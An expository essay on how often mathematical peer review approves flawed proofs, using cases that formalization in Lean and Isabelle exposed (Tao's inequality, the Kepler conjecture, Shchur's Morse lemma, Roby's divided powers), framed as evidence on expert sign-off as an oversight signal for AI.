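# How far peer review can be trusted as an oversight signal: the evidence from formalizing proofs

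## Refereeing, formal proof and human sign-off

In mathematical peer review, other specialists read a new paper before a journal publishes it. The journal's editors choose these referees and rely on their reports when deciding whether to accept the paper. A refereed proof is one that has passed this process. Mathematicians can now also check a proof much more strictly through formalization. Someone rewrites the proof's definitions, statements and arguments in a language that a computer can process, and a program then checks every step against the rules of logic. Mathematicians have formalized a good number of theorems that referees had already approved, and in those cases anyone can compare the results of the two checks.

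The comparison also interests people who supervise AI systems, because they often treat an expert's approval as settling whether a machine's reasoning is right. If experts approve many bad proofs, that practice is unreliable.

### What a referee's acceptance means

In *Accepted Proofs*, the number theorist Andrew Granville (2023) repeats the questions J. E. Littlewood used to ask of a paper: is it new, is it correct, is it surprising? Only the second concerns errors, and journals are careful about how much checking they request. The Annals of Statistics' *Guidelines for referees* ask referees to do their best to check that the arguments are technically correct, but remind them that responsibility rests with the authors. The Electronic Journal of Probability asks for less. It expects referees to notice implausible claims and broad errors of reasoning, but not to go line by line unless they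 feel that careful checking is crucial to the paper. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) also leave ultimate responsibility with authors, and advise editors to get at least three reports because "Referees sometimes make mistakes".

So a referee is expected to put serious effort into a paper but not to guarantee its result. Granville describes spending weeks on a 104-page submission without checking every detail, because he trusted the authors' technical skill and knew which parts of such an argument tend to go wrong.

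Readers treat a paper's acceptance as firmer than the referee's judgment behind it. A mathematician who needs a published theorem usually cites it without checking the proof, since nobody has time to re-prove everything a new paper depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck", in which researchers fall back on authors they know and journals they trust. So when a referee approves a paper despite doubts, later work still relies on its results without reservation.

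Acceptance also depends on more than correctness. Hiroki Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, an unrefereed essay by a forensic psychiatrist, separates five jobs that referees do at once. They judge whether the argument is free of gaps, whether the theorems mean what the introduction claims, whether the result matters and whether others can follow it. Through publication, they also help decide who gets credit. According to Fukui, a computer check does the first job and part of the second. This matters when counting errors, because a referee may reject a correct paper as uninteresting.

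We focus on the part of the verdict that bears on correctness, which we call sign-off. Sign-off is a human expert's judgement that a piece of reasoning is correct, such as a referee's acceptance or a grader's pass mark on a proof by a student or an AI system.

### How a proof assistant works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A patient person could in theory do this by hand, but the number of steps makes that hopeless in practice, so mathematicians use software called proof assistants. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

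To prove formally that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first writes a formal statement, which requires an explicit definition of "even". A whole number a is even when a = 2m for some whole number m. The statement is then that for all whole numbers a and b, if a = 2m for some m and b = 2n for some n, then a + b = 2k for some k. The formal proof has to provide that k. The choice k = m + n works, but the proof must also justify the equation 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which a teacher at a blackboard would treat as obvious. It does so by citing the distributive law, a theorem in the software's library with its own proof from the definitions of addition and multiplication.

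In Lean, a finished proof is a single, often enormous, expression called a proof term. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each inference in the term follows the rules and that the term proves exactly the stated theorem. Almost nobody writes proof terms by hand. Instead, users write short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this" or "finish by linear arithmetic", which search for the missing steps and assemble the term. Tactics are complicated programs and can contain bugs. According to Lean's reference manual, these bugs do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem.

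To trust the result, a reader then needs to trust only the axioms, the kernel, and the match between the formal statement and what the mathematician meant. Programmers have written independent kernels to check the same proofs.

Formal proofs are laborious to write. According to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*, every rule of inference and every step of a calculation must be justified, all the way down to the axioms. Lean's main library, mathlib, reduces this work because users can cite any of its nearly 300,000 theorems (by Hales's count). But they must still write out any step that is missing from the library, even if it is obvious to a person.

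Formalizing even a short proof can take a lot of writing. Terence Tao formalized his own paper, *A Maclaurin Type Inequality* (2023), and one proof that takes up less than a page became 200 lines of Lean. The proof uses the convexity of log(e^t + a), which any mathematician would accept as a calculus exercise. Tao reported in a post at the time that writing out that fact and the standard inequality he applied to it took about 50 lines.

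### The case n = 3

A few days later, the same project found a real error. It is a good example of how formalization finds errors because the mathematics is short enough to follow in full.

Tao's paper proves a version of Maclaurin's classical inequality that also allows negative numbers. Given n real numbers, let s_k be the average of all the products formed by choosing k of them, so that s_1 is the ordinary mean and s_n is the product of all n numbers. Maclaurin's inequality relates the sizes of s_1, s_2 and so on when the numbers are non-negative. For the reader's convenience, the paper first re-proves an older, weaker bound.

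That preliminary argument controls s_n by means of s_(n−1) and s_(n−2), at the cost of a factor of 2n raised to the power k/(2(n−k)), where k is 1 or 2. Tao wanted to apply the bound repeatedly, going down from n in steps of one or two, and these exponents do not add up neatly. So he replaced the exponent with a slightly larger one:

(1/2) log((n−1)/(n−k−1))

This is the difference between (1/2) log(n−1) and (1/2) log(n−k−1). When each step begins at the value where the previous one ended, the intermediate terms cancel and a single logarithm remains. Making the exponent larger only weakens the bound, which is harmless as long as the exponent stays finite.

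Tao had assumed that n was at least 3. When n = 3 and k = 2, the original exponent is 2/(2·1) = 1, but the denominator n−k−1 in its replacement is zero, which makes the replacement infinite. The inequality between the two exponents still holds in a sense, since 1 is less than infinity, but nothing useful follows from it.

This is very easy to miss on the page. In Lean, Tao could not use the expression until he had proved that its denominator was positive, which for k = 2 means proving 0 < n−3. He had only the hypothesis n > 2. He called a tactic named linarith, which tries to prove such inequalities by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. The tactic failed because n = 3 satisfies the hypothesis but violates the goal. Lean did not identify this case; Tao found it when he looked into the failure. In his post of 24 October 2023, he called the error a "small (but non-trivial) bug".

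The mistake was easy to fix. For any fixed n, applying the original bound repeatedly already gives the result with a worse constant, which takes care of the small values of n. The revised paper uses the logarithm only for n ≥ 4, where the denominator is at least 1, and a footnote records the mistake and how it was found using Lean. The main theorem was unaffected, and the faulty passage was a new proof of a known result. When the formalization was complete, Tao reported no other errors apart from very small typos. He estimated that the formalization took perhaps a hundred hours over a month, about twenty times as long as writing the paper.

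The faulty version was a preprint, a paper posted online without refereeing, and it was less than a month old, so none of this is evidence for or against referees. It is also unclear whether a referee would have done any damage by overlooking the case n = 3.

### Grading faults and counting them

"Formalization found an error" can describe a misprint or a theorem that fails, so a count of errors alone means little. The following sections grade each case on a four-level scale.

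A slip is a misprint or small misstatement that a competent reader can correct on sight, like the typos in Tao's paper. A fillable gap is a missing step or case that someone can supply by standard methods. Tao's n = 3 error is a mild example, since fixing it took a separate argument rather than just a corrected symbol. A broken proof is an argument that fails even though the theorem is true and can be proved another way. A false theorem is a published statement that has a counterexample.

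The boundaries are not always clear. A proof's author might take an afternoon to fill a gap that nobody else could fill, and years can pass before anyone knows whether an argument is broken or its theorem is false.

Two rates describe how a reviewer handles seriously flawed proofs. The detection rate is the share of these proofs that the reviewer rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share that the reviewer passes. A reviewer who receives twenty seriously flawed proofs and rejects fifteen has a detection rate of 75% and a false acceptance rate of 25%. Clearly, broken proofs and false theorems count as serious and slips do not, but people disagree about fillable gaps. A study that counts fillable gaps as serious will report quite different rates from one that leaves them out.

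The detection rate counts a correct verdict whether or not the reviewer found the fault. Fukui's essay describes such a case. Fukui had sent a number theory journal a long manuscript claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer declined it without looking for the mistake, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean. Fukui tried this with AI coding agents and could not prove one step. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial is not the square of another polynomial, but the argument required that its values never be square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. The reviewer reached the right verdict without finding this error, judging only from the record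 of earlier attempts. That method would be much less reliable for a flawed proof by an author with a good reputation.

The third quantity is the base rate, the share of submitted proofs that are sound before review. It does not depend on the reviewer's skill, but it has a large effect on the result, because the same reviewer will let through few bad proofs when nearly every submission is sound and many when most are not.

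Formalizing published papers shows what share of accepted proofs contain faults. This is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which is the share of seriously flawed proofs that referees accept. Rejected manuscripts are rarely formalized, so the evidence mostly leaves out the flawed proofs that referees caught. Measuring detection directly requires giving reviewers proofs whose faults are already known.

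### Why mathematics is a useful test of oversight

Scalable oversight methods supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Many of these methods still depend on human judgement at some point. A developer who trains or tests a model on mathematical reasoning needs labels that mark which answers are right. The labels the developer treats as correct are called the ground truth, and for written proofs they often come from human graders. If the graders pass bad proofs, training rewards the model for producing them.

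In most fields it is hard to find out how often experts approve work that is wrong. When an expert approves a legal analysis or a medical recommendation, there is usually no stricter check to run afterwards, and a second opinion is only another expert's judgment. Mathematics is one of the few fields that has a stricter check. After experts approve a proof, a proof assistant's kernel can verify every step, regardless of who wrote it or how plausible it looks.

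The obstacle to formalizing proofs used to be the labour involved. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-produced formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days. Such work, called autoformalization, makes formal checking feasible for ordinary papers as well as famous ones. Formal checking can even come before human review. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's Claude, in some 17 million lines of Lean. Fukui recounts that the Lean community certified it within a day, before there was a complete version that people could read. Such a case has no earlier human sign-off to test, so the useful evidence comes from proofs that people judged first.

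It is unclear how far referees' record carries over to people grading AI systems. Referees are specialists judging exact claims in a subject with an agreed idea of what an error is, so their record might make human review in general look more reliable than it is. But journals do not ask referees to check every line, and a grader told to find the first wrong step might do much better.

The evidence therefore has to show how likely a proof is to be sound once a competent expert has approved it, and which grades of fault the expert misses. For AI oversight, it also has to show whether these answers change when the author is a machine.

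## What referees check and how well people judge proofs

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to plant errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewer reports. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this with short papers sent to reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, and on average the reviewers missed most of the serious errors. It is unclear how far this result applies to mathematics, because a medical reviewer looks for weaknesses in a study's design and statistics and has to trust the data, whereas a mathematician has nearly the whole argument on the page.

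Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, noted that researchers had studied refereeing heavily in medicine but not at all in mathematics. Researchers have since interviewed editors and run small experiments with short proofs. This work shows what people do when they approve a proof, but not how often referees catch errors in research papers.

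### What referees do with a paper

The fullest account is Greiffenhagen (2024), *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and on 100 technical referee reports. Many of the editors began by explaining that referees do not read a paper line by line. A good referee works out the outline of the argument, finds the step where earlier attempts got stuck, and reads that part closely. One editor described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Referees also read more carefully when a result looks too strong for the technique behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague.

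Routine-looking passages get much less attention. One editor recalled reading the first part of a recent 34-page paper carefully, but "simply believed" the second part because it was so plausible.

These mathematicians typically took eight to ten hours to referee a paper, and this is a sensible way to spend that time. It should work well for errors where an expert expects trouble, but badly for an error like Tao's n = 3 case, which was in a new proof of a known bound that nobody had reason to doubt.

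Referees also consider who wrote the paper. The editors told Greiffenhagen that referees check papers by established authors less closely than those by new PhDs, at least for work within the author's own specialty, and check more closely when an author has a history of sloppy papers. One editor said the whole process would break down if every paper received the scrutiny given to a newcomer's. Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* describes how top journals first ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on a paper's significance and send it for a full review only if the answers are favourable.

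Editors usually ask only one referee for a full check, because they are reluctant to give two people so much work. Some referees certify that everything is correct. Others admit that they did not check every detail, or comment only on the first half of the paper. An editor who has already kept the author waiting for months may accept an incomplete report anyway. One editor said, "Most of the time, I grudgingly publish the paper as is." Readers can't tell which kind of report a published paper received.

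Referees rarely find an outright mistake. Much more often they report a step they cannot follow, and the author either supplies the details or, occasionally, withdraws the paper. Sometimes neither happens. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned only in conversation at a party that this was because the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake.

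Mathematicians leave many steps out on purpose, so a missing step isn't suspicious in itself. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose work Geist and colleagues discuss, separates steps that the author worked out and omitted for brevity from "untraversed" gaps, which look the same on the page but which the author never verified directly. Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about their refereeing and concluded in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. That fits the reports in Greiffenhagen's collection, where referees keep asking authors how they got from one line to the next.

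These interviews have limits. The editors came mostly from higher-ranking journals, chose which reports to share, and often never hear about it when peer review fails.

The survey evidence is thinner. Geist and colleagues wrote to 27 editors, nine each from journals they judged to be top, middle and lower level, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some, though one of the six said that checking some would realistically be enough. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middle ones. These figures are guesses by a handful of people, not detection rates, and an editor finds out that a referee missed an error only if someone else later catches it.

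Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree with each other. Since mathematics journals tend to use one referee, they turned to conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, where papers also prove theorems. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two referees agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6. In the version used, verdicts one category apart count as half an agreement. The mathematics conference scored 0.78 and the computer science conferences between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

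This agreement is encouraging, since referees who were guessing would not agree so often. But two referees who both trust a famous author will agree whether or not the proof is correct. The verdicts covered both importance and correctness, and conference referees may say they did not check the details.

### Watching mathematicians judge proofs

In interviews, people describe what they remember doing, which may differ from what they do. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) observed eight research mathematicians, none of them a number theorist, as they thought aloud while judging up to eight short arguments in number theory. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' work and four as ones a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

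Seven of the eight first checked the overall structure, for example whether the argument assumed what it was supposed to prove, and then went through it line by line. So they read more thoroughly than many referees do. Even so, of the 225 assertions they could reasonably have questioned, they accepted 122 immediately and without comment. They rejected 20 and could not decide about six.

In the other 77 cases, the mathematicians hesitated and then found a reason to agree. They built something close to a rigorous proof in only 15, and relied on an informal reason in 33 and on examples in 19. One assertion was that 3^a + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. One mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The assertion is true because 3² = 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so every even power of 3 does too. But the mathematician did not give this proof, and a single example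 would have supported many false assertions just as well.

Even so, for six of the eight arguments, everyone who reached a verdict reached the same one. The main disagreement was over a student's argument that went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". Five participants called it invalid, two called it valid and one declined to say. They all knew the theorem about prime numbers that justifies the step. They disagreed because they did not know whether the student was entitled to use it.

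The setting was artificial, since nobody spent more than twenty minutes on an argument and only two people finished all eight. A referee has more time and usually knows the field, but also has a far longer paper to read.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found much more disagreement when they asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted the proof did not change their minds when shown a reason that others had given for rejecting it.

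Mathematicians who approved a proof because they missed a flaw would presumably withdraw their approval once someone pointed it out. These mathematicians mostly didn't, which suggests that they understood the objection and thought it did not matter. If so, the experiment mainly shows that mathematicians disagree about how much a proof may leave out. That disagreement is a problem for anyone who uses their verdicts as labels, but a different problem from missed errors.

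How much mathematicians agree also depends on the argument they are judging. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid. The participants disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as unusual. So the calculus proof may have been a borderline case. But agreement that standard proofs are valid doesn't show whether the same people would notice a subtle flaw in an argument that looked standard.

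Verdicts also depend on the supposed author. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they tend to assume an odd-looking step is wrong if a student wrote it, but would work hard to make sense of the same step from a colleague. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) tested this in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* and found that nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. It is hard to say whether this habit would make someone harsher or more lenient when grading an AI system, which has no career behind it but can write like an experienced author.

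### Katz, Wiles and the value of a persistent question

Refereeing can be much better than this. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of a large part of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture about elliptic curves. Earlier work had shown that this part implied Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles submitted the proof to the Annals of Mathematics, and two referees spent a summer checking it. One of them, Nick Katz, kept emailing Wiles to ask how particular steps worked. Wiles easily answered most of the questions, but one that he couldn't answer exposed a fundamental flaw.

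According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021), Wiles tried to repair the proof, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and by September 1994 they were almost ready to give up. While trying to work out exactly why his method failed, Wiles realized that it gave him what he needed to make an approach he had tried three years earlier work. The corrected proof was published in 1995 as two papers. The theorem was therefore true, but the 1993 proof was flawed, and a referee found the error before publication.

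Katz had already attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem. He was just as expert then, but he could accept a step in a lecture if it sounded right, whereas refereeing required him to understand how it worked.

Something similar happened a century earlier. In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a prize competition with an essay on the motion of three bodies under gravity, and a jury of three eminent mathematicians praised it lavishly and gave him the prize. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor at the journal that was about to print it, then asked Poincaré about passages he found hard to understand. By the end of 1889 Poincaré had admitted that his claimed proof of the stability of the solar system was invalid. According to Brent, Poincaré discovered chaos while correcting the proof.

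In both cases, an early expert reading missed a serious error and a later reading led to its discovery. This supports the caution of mathematicians who won't build on a result until several experts say they have checked its proof. In *The role of testimony in mathematics*, Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020) argue that each extra check makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways. If two referees each independently missed a quarter of seriously flawed proofs, both would miss only about 6% of them. A second referee helps less if both skip the same plausible passages, which seems likely when both are specialists who know where the hard part should be.

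We shouldn't treat the summer Katz spent checking Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as typical. Wiles had announced one of the most famous results in mathematics, and referees spend a day or two on most papers. Even referees willing to spend as long as it takes may be unable to check a whole proof, as happened with the Kepler conjecture, where they could not check all of the computations.

### A forecast instead of a search

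The reviewer of Fukui's magic-square manuscript took the opposite approach to Katz and declined the paper because claimed proofs of that problem are almost always wrong. Fukui calls this a forecast that the proof would be wrong rather than a finding that it was.

Formalization eventually exposed the gap. The sixty-page argument was an induction on the number of distinct primes that divide the entries of the square and leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but Fukui could not complete the general step. Lean played a fairly modest part in locating the gap. It confirmed that the theorem would follow from one further claim, but Fukui first had to state that claim as an explicit hypothesis, and only then was it clear that the manuscript did not prove it.

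A referee who had looked for the error might easily have missed it. The faulty step assumes that a polynomial that is not the square of another polynomial never takes a square number as its value. Suppose a referee tests this on t² + 1 with t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The values are 2, 5, 10 and so on, and none is a square. Among the non-negative whole numbers, only t = 0 gives a square. Trying an example or two, as Weber's participants sometimes did, would probably have made the step look correct.

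It was still reasonable to rely on the forecast, because few number theorists would have agreed to search sixty pages for a mistake that was almost certainly there. But a reviewer who rejects every claimed proof of a famous problem catches every flawed one without reading anything, and will also reject the first correct proof. When the author is well known, the same kind of forecast makes acceptance more likely.

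### Errors in trusted papers

Fukui recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, discovered a mistake in a key lemma of one of his important papers years after it was published. Another of his well-known papers, written in 1989 and published in 1991, claimed something false. He believed such errors went unnoticed because nobody checks a hard technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author. He concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness on a large scale, and he spent his last years developing foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

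One of Greiffenhagen's editors described the same danger. The editor said the difficult papers are those in which a very good mathematician gives a deeply and subtly wrong proof of a technical result that everyone expects to be true. The referee's usual signals are all reassuring in such cases, because the author is reliable, the result is plausible, and the method looks strong enough. Someone still has to check the steps, but these signals make that work seem unnecessary.

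Other errors survive even though they are easy to find. In 2021 Brent was reading a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Léo Agélas, who had borrowed an argument from a 2016 paper in a refereed journal. That paper claimed a formula which, after rearrangement, says that for every whole number s greater than 1,

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

Here ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) is the same sum over the primes only. Brent put s = 2 and got about 1.2159 on the left and 1.2230 on the right, so the theorem was false. A short computer calculation could have exposed this before publication, but by the time anyone did one, another author had already relied on the theorem.

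Brent admits that one of his own papers contained significant errors that were found only after 21 years, although other authors had referred to it several times. In another case, the Transactions of the American Mathematical Society had accepted a paper by Hans Rademacher on the Riemann hypothesis and scheduled it for May 1945, but Rademacher withdrew it after Carl Siegel found a flaw.

We can't count such errors by counting corrections. *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (Grcar, 2013) found, according to Fukui's summary, that mathematics publishes very few corrections even though its papers are not notably freer of error than those in other fields. Greiffenhagen's editors suggested that this is because someone, often the author, usually discovers a mistake when trying to use the result. If nobody uses the paper, the mistake can remain indefinitely.

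The same editors thought serious mistakes were rare. Greiffenhagen sees some support for this in the stories mathematicians tell one another about the known cases. I find that fairly convincing for important papers, which many people study and build on, but much less convincing for the rest of the literature, where there may be no one to find the mistakes.

### When experts cannot settle it

Heavy scrutiny does not always settle whether a proof is correct either. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. Take positive whole numbers a, b and c that share no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, and let d be the product of the distinct primes that divide any of them. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that d is rarely much smaller than c.

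Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported in 2018 that Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture had a gap at a step called Corollary 3.12, and that no small modification could repair it. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the argument. A refereed journal published the proof in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision. Mathematicians in general have still not accepted the proof.

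*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) suggests that the dispute over Mochizuki's argument may be a "deep" disagreement, in which the two sides share no principle that could settle the matter. If so, it may not end as one would ordinarily expect, with one side pointing to a line and the other conceding, and a third expert would only add another opinion. Formalization might do better because it would force someone to write out the disputed step in full, but Fukui notes that nobody has formalized the argument. For now we can't say whether the journal's referees accepted a flawed proof or the critics rejected a correct one.

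## Gaps found in published mathematics by hand formalization

Mathematicians have used formalization to settle whether a proof was correct when its referees could not. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The proof went through an unusually long review, and then people, rather than an AI system, formalized it completely.

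### The Kepler conjecture

The Annals of Mathematics gave the proof to an unusually large panel of twelve referees. The argument depended partly on computer programs, for which Hales had written more than 50,000 lines of code and Ferguson another 137,000. The referees ran a seminar on the proof for years, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step and tested particular claims. In 2002 they reported that they had found no errors. But they could not check all the computations, and Fukui recounts that they declared themselves only "99% certain". An editor told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had run out of energy. The Annals published a shortened version in 2005 anyway, and Discrete and Computational Geometry published the full proof in 2006.

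By then Hales had started a project, called Flyspeck, to bypass the referees. Hales (2024) says in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that it grew out of frustration with the delay. Flyspeck began in January 2003 and ended in August 2014 with about half a million lines of formal proof. Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and counts himself a revisionist. He rewrote the proof in much greater detail as a "blueprint" for his collaborators to work from. The team found a serious gap while preparing this text.

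The gap was in the main estimate, the most technical part of the written argument. The proof takes one ball, joins up the centres of its neighbours, and projects the resulting network onto a sphere around the central ball, where it divides the surface into regions. The estimate requires the boundary of each region to be a simple polygon, but some regions are not like this. For example, a region might contain a separate triangle that is not connected to its outer boundary. Hales and Ferguson dealt with such a triangle by sliding it rigidly across the sphere until it was close enough to the outer boundary to add a new edge between them. The slide does not change the quantities in the estimate, so nothing is lost by assuming that it has taken place. But they had not considered that a ball at one of the triangle's corners might first hit another ball hidden behind an existing edge, which would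 stop the slide before a new edge could form.

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009; journal publication 2010) takes about thirteen pages to prove that this collision can't happen. Whenever an edge hides one ball from another in this way, the surrounding balls keep the two apart. The original claim was therefore correct, but its proof had left out a case, which makes this a large but fillable gap. The paper fills it with the kind of argument used throughout the original proof, showing that a handful of points cannot all lie at the required distances from each other.

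A person found this gap while writing out the argument for other people to formalize. In Tao's n = 3 case, by contrast, a Lean tactic failed and Tao then looked for the reason. Some of the benefit of formalization comes from having to write everything down, which a referee with unlimited patience could do without a computer.

The referees had mostly made spot checks. The editors of the 2006 publication wrote that detailed checking had found specific assertions "essentially correct in every case tested", but spot checks can easily miss rare faults. If one step in a hundred were faulty, referees who tested thirty steps chosen at random would find no fault about 74% of the time. The referees were right to be confident in the theorem, which is true, but the text they had approved was incomplete, so whether their 99% was a good estimate depends on which of the two they meant.

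The 2010 revision also lists more than forty smaller corrections to the published proof. Most are slips, such as "start" for "star" or 0.2274 for 0.02274. A few are more serious. One lemma relied on a bound that did not follow directly from the earlier theorem cited for it, and the correction needs several paragraphs of new argument and further computer calculations.

A much larger number appears in the project's official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, where Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report that they corrected "hundreds of small errors" during formalization. The team formalized the blueprint, which divides space differently from the original proof, and revised it as they went along. Some of the errors may have been in passages that no referee ever saw, so the number shouldn't be read as a count of errors the referees missed. Because the team formalized the blueprint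 and not the original proof, they say they can't certify the original as free of error.

Another part of the project shows that unchecked work can be correct. Any counterexample to the conjecture would correspond to a tame graph, Hales's term for a network that satisfies a list of conditions. A Java program had produced a list of all the tame graphs, and the proof ruled them out one at a time. If the program had missed one, the proof would have had a gap. According to Hales and colleagues, the referees gave the program's 2,000 or more lines of code only "a passing glance". Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow then rebuilt the enumeration in Isabelle and proved that it was complete. The original list turned out to contain every graph it needed. It had 5,128 graphs when 2,771 would have been enough, but the extra graphs did no harm because they only added cases to rule out.

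### A reversed inequality

The Kepler referees knew that they had not checked everything. In the next case, a journal accepted an ordinary paper with no such warning, and the fault was on a single line.

Shchur (2013), *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, appeared in the Journal of Functional Analysis. The Morse lemma is a basic fact about hyperbolic spaces, where triangles are thin and paths that diverge do so very quickly. It says that a route between two points that is never too wasteful stays within a certain distance of the shortest path, however long the route is. Two numbers define "too wasteful": λ limits how far the route can stretch distances, and C allows for a fixed amount of wandering. Shchur proved that the distance from the shortest path is at most Kλ²(C + δ), where δ measures how thin the triangles are and the constant K is about 37,700. This formula cannot be improved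 except by making K smaller.

Sébastien Gouëzel was building a library of results about hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle when he noticed that part of Shchur's proof did not work. The proof has a decreasing sequence of numbers X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ and claims that

Σ e^(−X_i) · (X_(i−1) − X_i) ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) dt

Each term on the left is the area of a rectangle whose base runs from X_i up to X_(i−1) and whose height is the value of e^(−t) at the left-hand end. Since e^(−t) falls as t increases, that is its highest value on the base, so the rectangle covers the area under the curve and more. The sum therefore overestimates that area, but the proof treated it as an underestimate. The claim fails, for example, for a single step from 10 down to 0, where the left side is 1 × 10 = 10 and the right side is 1.

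Gouëzel and Shchur repaired the proof in *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (2018). They kept Shchur's overall strategy but needed a new, more complicated argument for the step that had failed. The journal accepted their corrigendum (Gouëzel and Shchur, 2019) in February 2019, a little over six years after the original paper appeared online.

This proof was broken because it used a false inequality, which no added detail could fix, whereas the Kepler proof only needed to rule out a possibility it had missed. The theorem still held, and its constant fell from about 37,700 to 92, partly because the formalizers tried harder to make it small. Isabelle helped by letting them tighten one part of the proof and see immediately whether anything else stopped working.

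Of all these cases, this is the clearest example of a referee accepting a proof with a serious fault. The paper was a normal submission to a respectable journal, which took almost eleven months to accept it. The fault was in the published text rather than in a later rewriting. The faulty step compares a sum with an integral, which is routine for analysts, and the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed said that referees tend to skim routine steps.

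Gouëzel and Shchur briefly mention another oversight. A standard lemma says that one can replace a wandering route with a smoother one that has the same endpoints. This is true only if the endpoints are far enough apart, and authors usually leave that condition out, as in two books from 1990 and 1999 that Gouëzel and Shchur cite. The lemma as printed is strictly false, but the condition holds whenever anyone uses the lemma, so the omission has done no damage.

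### Divided powers

The longest-lasting fault was in algebra. Mathematicians often need the expression xⁿ/n!, for example in power series, but some number systems do not allow the division. In arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even, 2 equals 0, so dividing by 2! means dividing by zero. The theory of divided powers instead uses operations γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which follow the rules that x, x²/2!, x³/3! and so on would follow if they existed. One rule is n!·γₙ(x) = xⁿ, which requires no division. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) traces the detailed theory for ordinary commutative rings to Norbert Roby.

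About sixty years ago, Roby proved that a certain "universal" algebra has divided power operations. It is easy to show that there is at most one way to define them, but hard to show that there is any. His idea was to reduce the problem to a simple case built from the whole numbers, where one can introduce fractions and divide by n!. According to *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), the mistake is in his Lemma 8, where he misquoted the rule for what happens to the algebra when the number system underneath it changes. As a result, he claimed that two algebras were equivalent when the rule did not show this.

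Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found the mistake while translating this theory into Lean. They were working towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London that depends on a lot of older algebra. Mathematicians soon fixed the error, according to a summary of a New Scientist report that Wheeler passed on to a mailing list about another proof system.

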